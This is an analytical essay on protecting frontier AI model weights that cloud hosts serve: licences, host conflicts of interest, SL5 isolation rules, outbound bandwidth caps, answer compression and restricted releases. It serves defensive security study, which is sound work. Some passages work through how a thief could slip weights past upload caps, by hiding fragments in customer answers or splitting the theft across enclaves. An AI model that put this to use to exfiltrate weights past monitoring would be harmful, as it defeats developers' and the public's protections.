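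The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also examined whether the partnerships counted as mergers it could review. It closed its cases on Amazon's and Google's dealings with Anthropic in 2024 and its case on Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, all without a full investigation. It found, for example, that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, but a host can hold a complete copy of a model without any influence over the company that made it.

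### When copying is not theft

The dishonest executive in Habryka's scenario has to take the weights secretly, but an executive at a host whose licence covers the weights could ask a team to copy them. If the purpose falls within the licence, the copying is lawful, and a confidential-computing system that blocked it would deny the host something it had paid for. Laws that require developers to report unauthorised access wouldn't apply either.

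A copy that a partner makes lawfully can still be stolen by someone else. In the earlier example, the total yearly risk was 9.2%, with 0.5% for the cluster and 3% for each of three hosts. If one host's researchers keep another copy in a separate environment that also has a 3% risk, the total rises to 11.9%. Even if the developer spent heavily on securing its cluster, the overall risk could still rise because a partner exercised its rights.

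Only the contract stops such a host from also removing the developer's safeguards. A host with the weights, the inference code and the right to fine-tune could strip them out of GPT-6 Astra, for example, just as a thief could. It might do so for a good reason, such as letting its own security staff look for flaws in the host's software. OpenAI could forbid this or require the host to get approval, but it could object to a violation only if it found out.

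NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that customer verification varies depending on where the customer buys access to the model. Verification addresses misuse by customers, not theft of the weights, but this variation shows how a safeguard can weaken when another company has to carry it out.

A licence to use the weights does not include permission to pass them on. A Microsoft engineer who sold a GPT model to a criminal gang would be stealing it, whatever rights Microsoft itself had. But the licence makes such a theft easier to hide. Opening the files, the engineer's first step, could be an ordinary part of the job, and monitoring works best when almost nobody has a reason to access the weights.

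### Confidentiality, liability and money

A host that used a partner's weights in ways the contract forbade could be liable under US trade-secret law, which applies to companies that receive a secret under a duty to limit its use. The developer could sue for damages and ask a court to stop the host from selling anything built with the weights. But these remedies come only after the misuse, and only if the developer discovers it. The contracts' limits on damages are also not public.

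Hosts that own shares in a developer lose money if its models leak. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds roughly 9% of it, according to a Bloomberg calculation published in Hindustan Times. Both companies therefore have a strong interest in keeping criminals and foreign spies away from the weights.

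Owning shares in a partner deters a host much less when the host would gain from the misuse. Suppose a host uses a partner's weights to improve its own model and takes $10 billion of business from the partner. A host that owns 27% of the partner would lose $2.7 billion through its shares and still be $7.3 billion ahead. With a 9% stake it would be $9.1 billion ahead, so in either case only the risk of discovery would deter it.

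Ownership also gives Amazon and Google little formal power to demand wider access to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, and Rijo reported that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. But Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and a developer that needs money or chips may agree to terms that shareholders couldn't impose by vote.

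Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, about $269 billion in all. It must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, so it can't easily punish a host by taking its work elsewhere. Proven misuse of the weights might release it from the contract, depending on terms that are not public, and the host could then lose a great deal of future business.

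Anthropic also depends on its hosts for sales. The three clouds brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* puts total revenue for those six months at $16.3 billion, so the clouds' share was about $7.8 billion. A developer this dependent on its hosts might hesitate to accuse one over a few suspicious log entries. The larger threat to a host is probably still losing its other customers' trust.

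### Hosts that build competing models

In its filing, Anthropic calls the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It warns that they can see its pricing and commercial terms and could favour their own models. Reuters reported that Anthropic also warned that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing power. A host could do all of this without accessing the weights, and with less risk than stealing a model, since giving its own product a better place in the marketplace is usually legal.

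The filing also warns of theft. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the possible thieves include nation-states, company insiders, people hired under false identities and employees pressured by outsiders. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so neither warning shows that Anthropic expects a particular host to misuse Claude.

The conflict of interest looks sharpest between Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement that confirmed Microsoft's long-term rights to the weights also freed it to pursue AGI without OpenAI. It may therefore be lawful for Microsoft to use OpenAI's model to build a better one of its own, which Habryka feared a host might do secretly. OpenAI accepted this in exchange for money, computing power and more freedom to work with others. For OpenAI, Microsoft's use of the weights is a commercial loss, and the security problem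 is whether Microsoft can keep them from everyone else.

Amazon and Google also develop models that compete with Claude, but no published terms give them the right to learn from its weights. If their contracts forbid it, compliance depends only on their own discipline and whatever checks Anthropic negotiated. Each could separate the staff who run partners' models from those who build its own. This separation would also reduce the damage from an intruder who broke into the research side.

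None of these company statements, regulators' findings or reports on Anthropic's filing documents a host using a partner's weights outside its rights. The FTC described what the partnerships made possible and didn't accuse anyone of doing it. Because the hosts have so much to lose, the lack of documented cases is some reason to think deliberate misuse is rare. It is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary theft, because permitted and forbidden uses can start from the same authorised copy, and the host usually keeps the records that would tell them apart.

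A developer negotiating a new contract could ask for those records. It could also require the host to state the purposes of each copy, limit which teams may use it, and prove that it has been deleted when the agreement ends. A developer that controlled the decryption key could enforce some of these terms itself. Such terms would be harder to impose on a host that already has the weights and a licence to run them through 2032.

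## Whether a publicly served model can be held to the highest security level

Better contracts and a decryption key held by the developer would make a hosted copy safer, but would still leave it well short of SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states. An ordinary cloud marketplace conflicts with several of the network requirements in the SL5 Task Force's draft standard.

### A network without customers

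Thiergart and colleagues start with a network that has no outside connections. It can join several sites, including a research office in San Francisco, if every site follows the same rules and each link between sites runs through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Staff use the network to train models, do research and run finished models for the company's own work. The public cannot reach any machine on it.

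The models are in weight enclaves, which are groups of machines isolated from the rest of the network. These are different from the protected region inside a processor that confidential computing uses. Each weight enclave has to be in a single building, but it isn't settled whether it needs its own rack, its own room or the whole building. Its machines run only code that someone has tested and signed. Researchers can't program on them interactively, but they can send the model questions from elsewhere on the network. Any experiment the model writes runs on confined machines outside the enclave.

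A hardware limit caps how much data can leave each enclave per second, and is meant to hold even if an undetected intruder controls the computers inside. Anything too big for the cap is carried out on encrypted drives. Two enclaves can't have a direct network link, which may rule out training one model across distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative workaround for reinforcement learning, in which the sites would exchange updates on drives once a day.

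The rooms follow the standard that US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material. They have no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Only people in the highest of five clearance tiers may enter without an escort, and at least two must be present at all times.

### Which rules a marketplace breaks

Amazon, Microsoft and Google could meet some of these rules by spending enough money. They already run clouds for top-secret government data, so they know how to build such rooms and vet a small group of technicians to work in pairs.

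Cloud marketplaces can't meet the ban on outside connections, because they exist to take requests from the internet. A host can put gateways and filters between customers and the model, but a path between them remains, and anyone who opens an account can look for flaws along it.

Hosts would also have to give up much of their central management. A cloud company normally uses shared systems to update software and move spare capacity across its regions, and those systems would connect enclaves that the Task Force wants to keep apart. Each new site would need a delivery of encrypted drives, and every site would need another for each new version of the model. A developer with three hosts and four sites at each would have to arrange twelve deliveries per release.

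Thiergart and colleagues' network supports only internal deployment, so they don't claim that it suits a marketplace. A developer could follow the standard exactly and still sell the same model through Bedrock, but then one copy would be at SL5 and others at a lower level. By Habryka's reasoning, a thief would target the less secure copies.

Other work on data-centre security has not filled this gap. The Foundation for American Innovation reviewed only training sites and warned that the problem "becomes fractal" as functions such as inference are included. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft covers both training and inference, but its recommendations are basic.

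### How slowly the data would have to leave

The Task Force has not chosen a figure for its outbound cap. Even a cap of one megabyte a second would let a thief copy out a one-terabyte model in 11.6 days. For the theft to take a year, the cap would have to be about 32 kilobytes a second.

Answers sent to customers count toward the same cap. A service that produces 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends 400 kilobytes a second, more than twelve times what the one-year cap allows. That rate is enough to transfer the whole model in 29 days.

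A busy service produces far more than that. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) studied network limits as a way to prove that a company isn't secretly training a model. They estimated that one rack of 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion weights, must send about 1.4 megabytes a second, even at two bytes per token. A single rack running at full speed could therefore exceed a cap of one megabyte a second with legitimate answers alone.

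Thiergart and colleagues write that a cap works only if the protected model is "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Otherwise, the developer needs other controls. A model used internally by a few hundred researchers easily meets this condition, but a popular product probably doesn't. In *Text compression can help secure model weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte in size. A cap that let all that text through would delay a thief by about one day.

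A reader of their post thought both figures could be higher. OpenAI was handling about 8.64 trillion tokens a day through its API in October 2025. If a tenth of those were output, as the reader guessed for the industry, OpenAI was producing ten million output tokens a second. At four bytes per token, it would have needed about 1,250 enclaves to serve them all under the one-year cap. Splitting the traffic this way also weakens the protection, because a thief who controls twelve enclaves can take a different piece of the model from each and finish in a month instead of a year.

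### Hiding a model in ordinary answers

These times assume that the thief uses all the permitted bandwidth, which would leave none for customers. When another reader asked whether someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, Rinberg agreed that they would. A cap doesn't have to stop a theft by itself, because it also gives the developer time to notice and respond.

A more careful intruder would hide small pieces of the weights in real answers and collect them through ordinary customer accounts. This gets easier as the model becomes more popular. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* estimated that, if each customer session leaked 128 bytes, stealing a 0.64-terabyte model would take 550 months at ten million sessions a month and five and a half months at a billion.

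In Redwood Research's February 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt suggested regularly shuffling the order of the numbers inside the model in a way that doesn't change its answers. Pieces stolen on different days would then no longer fit together easily. He also proposed having several independent devices count the data on the outgoing cable, so that an intruder would have to fool all of them.

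Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that the whole approach would cheaply guarantee that a thief had to get past the building's physical security, and about a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence. He was more hopeful about a company's best model than about its cheaper ones, which are smaller and often produce far more text.

### Sending fewer bytes

A developer can ease the trade-off by compressing the answers. In Greenblatt's design, the strong model runs in an inner data centre, while an outer data centre serves customers and holds only a weaker model that the developer could tolerate losing. Both sites use the weaker model to predict the next word of each answer. Where the prediction is good, the inner site needs to send almost nothing, so it uses most of its bandwidth for words that the weaker model predicted poorly. The outer site then rebuilds the full answer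 and sends it to the customer.

Rinberg and colleagues, who include Anthropic staff, tested this and more drastic methods. The table applies their results to the service that sends 400 kilobytes a second.

| Method | Size after compression | Data sent per second | Time for one terabyte to leave | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 400 kB | 29 days | |
| Ordinary file compression | About 33% | 132 kB | 88 days | Still far above the one-year cap |
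| Prediction by a weaker model | About 10% | 40 kB | 289 days | Extra computing at both sites |
| Shortening the answer, then predicting it | About 3% | 12 kB | 2.6 years | Changes the wording; tested on maths and coding |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06% to 0.4% | 0.24 to 1.6 kB | 20 to 132 years | Often fails |

In the last method, a small model outside attempts the problem and generates ten yes-or-no questions for the strong model, such as whether its approach to an integral is right. The small model then revises its attempt. The inner site can work out these questions itself, so only the ten one-bit answers have to leave. The method closed 23% to 72% of the gap between Anthropic's small Haiku model and its larger Opus model on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Rinberg and colleagues say it isn't ready for real use.

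Prediction by a weaker model is closer to practical, and it would bring this service near the one-year cap. Even with it, OpenAI's estimated traffic would need about 125 enclaves.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce how much data leaves the enclave. The enclave could remove the model's intermediate reasoning and send only the final answer, or combine many results into one. It could also send a plan to a less capable model outside, which would carry it out. These methods suit research better than a marketplace, because a customer who asks for 5,000 lines of code wants all of them.

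### RAND's secure inference data centres

In August 2026, RAND answered Thiergart's question about whether inference could continue at SL5, concluding that it can in buildings designed solely for that purpose.

RAND has designed a secure data centre for inference, which means running models that have already been trained. The design strictly separates the system into parts so that an intruder in one can't move freely into the others. Some of the parts are connected by one-way links called data diodes. A diode might be an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data has no physical route back. Hackers usually need to send a command, see what happened and adjust. A diode makes that much harder, but any link that carries answers out could still carry stolen data.

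Information still has to cross between the parts, and RAND wants formal verification of the protocols that control this. Engineers write an exact description of what a component may do and prove mathematically that it can't do anything else. Testing can miss an unusual input that breaks a system, whereas a proof covers every input, provided the description is right. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple components, which is one reason for RAND to leave out every feature the facility doesn't need.

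In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer, who works at RAND, and Young reached a similar design a few months earlier. They listed the steps involved in running an AI data centre and cut as many steps and features as they could. Their design has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what can enter the building. It runs intermittently, for users who can wait. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". If that is right, Amazon couldn't turn an ordinary Bedrock region into an SL5 site by adding controls to it.

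The same simplicity makes RAND's facility a poor commercial product. Developers often change their inference software to save money and add features, but the facility's software must stay fixed, perhaps even after someone finds a flaw in it. Limited connectivity also restricts who can use the service, and restricted physical access slows repairs. RAND therefore recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A military planner or a disaster agency may accept these limits to keep the model secret, but most businesses would choose a competitor.

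RAND considers the technology proven, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps. Nobody has yet shown publicly what a system built with it would cost, or how much work that system could do when running a frontier model.

### Measures short of SL5

A developer can reduce the risk to a publicly served model without meeting SL5. The table lists the likely drawbacks of five measures, inferred from how such services work.

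| Measure | Speed | Capacity | Resilience | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use fewer regions | Slightly slower for distant customers | Limited to the chips in those regions | One outage affects more customers | Loses customers whose data must stay in their country |
| Run inference itself inside a host's building | Little change | Can't easily borrow the host's spare machines | Depends on the developer's own engineers | Loses customers who want only the host to handle their data |
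| Delay the marketplace release | Marketplace customers wait weeks or months | The developer must meet early demand itself | Fewer alternatives if its own service fails | Some sales come later or go to rivals |
| Approve each customer | Vetting takes time | Needs far fewer machines | Little change | Loses most buyers |
| Sell a smaller model | Faster answers | Each chip serves more customers | Easy to run in many places | Lower prices and weaker results |

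Using fewer regions protects more against spies who need physical access to a building than against hackers who break into the shared management system. A developer that runs inference itself is better protected against those hackers, but the host's staff can still reach the hardware. The two measures work well together because a developer can more easily afford its own guards and locked cages at two sites than at twenty.

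A three-month delay would use up most of the lead that closed models have over free ones, which averages four months. Anthropic's marketplace sales averaged about $1.3 billion a month in the first half of 2026, so the delay would put at most $3.9 billion at risk. The loss would probably be much smaller, because many customers would keep buying the previous model or go to Anthropic directly. However, the delay would do little about a dangerous skill that free models still lacked at the time of the marketplace release.

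A developer can keep its strongest model in the enclave by selling a smaller one. It trains the smaller model on the strong model's answers, a process called distillation, and gives the hosts only the smaller model. The training would probably have to happen inside the enclave too, because a set of 100 billion tokens takes up about 400 gigabytes and would need nearly five months to leave under the one-year cap. The finished small model could leave on a drive in an afternoon.

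The smaller model would be easier to steal than the original and cheaper for the thief to run, so distillation works only if the developer could accept having it stolen. A model nearly as good as the original at finding software flaws would need nearly the same protection. The developer would have to test for dangerous skills after distillation and perhaps deliberately leave some out.

### Claude Mythos Preview

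Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good test of whether limiting who can use a model also protects its weights. Only launch partners and some maintainers of critical software could use the model. Misuse by customers was a more immediate concern than theft.

The restriction did not reduce the number of hosts. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to the approved organisations through its own API and the marketplaces of all three hyperscalers, as it did its ordinary models. Amazon ran a copy on Bedrock, and Google probably ran one for Vertex AI. Microsoft probably did not, because Claude models on Foundry, including those anyone could buy, still ran on Anthropic's infrastructure at the time. An Amazon insider therefore had as much chance of reaching Mythos Preview as of reaching a public model, unless Amazon added protections that it hasn't described.

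Restricting customers could still have helped in other ways. With only a few dozen customer organisations, a host can serve the model from one or two sites, fewer people can attack it through a customer account, and anyone who behaves oddly is easier to investigate.

The biggest security opportunity in the restricted release was to cap outgoing data tightly. If 50 organisations each received ten million tokens a day (an invented figure), the model would send two gigabytes a day, or about 23 kilobytes a second. That fits under the one-year cap without compression, as long as customers accept a queue at busy times. Compressing the output using a weaker model's predictions would reduce the rate to 2.3 kilobytes a second, at which a thief would need more than 13 years to take a terabyte. A restricted release can therefore make strong protection practical, but the developer has to build that protection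 and require every host to use it.

According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Anthropic's ASL-3 measures already include limits on outgoing data. Whether Anthropic or Amazon tightened them for Mythos Preview isn't public. The later Mythos 5.2 would have gained much less from tighter limits, because Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the general public as Fable 5.2.

### Serving widely or serving narrowly

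For each set of weights, a developer has to choose between serving the model to anyone at perhaps SL3 or SL4 and serving it to a few users at something closer to SL5.

Serving a model widely makes most sense if its theft by a state would do limited harm. Lower security levels can stop most criminals, and a state with strong AI companies may soon have a similar model of its own. Wide service also lets hospitals, banks and software maintainers use the model, including to defend themselves. The income pays for research and for better security at the developer. A developer that gave up this income might fall behind a rival that took fewer precautions, and whose model would then be the most valuable to steal.

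The case for narrow service is strongest for a model that could find serious flaws in almost any software, or do most of the work of building its successor. A state that stole such a model could do lasting damage before anyone caught up. If the developer gains most from using the model in its own research, as the Task Force expects, the developer also loses less by keeping it off the marketplaces. Thiergart has suggested that governments could reward higher security with cheaper power, which would offset some of the lost revenue. Narrow service also has a drawback for society, because the developer or a government decides who gets the best model and everyone else has to use a weaker one.

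OpenAI served GPT-6 Astra widely, although it rated the model's cybersecurity skills as Critical. It could defend that choice by pointing to Astra's safeguards against misuse and to the defenders who use it, but those safeguards do nothing once someone has the weights. Given that rating, OpenAI could reasonably have served Astra narrowly under a tight cap for a few months, then moved it to the marketplaces once defenders had fixed the worst flaws. Restricting access after a wide release is much harder, because Amazon has promised to keep Astra available until at least September 2027, and withdrawing the model would not recover any stolen copy.
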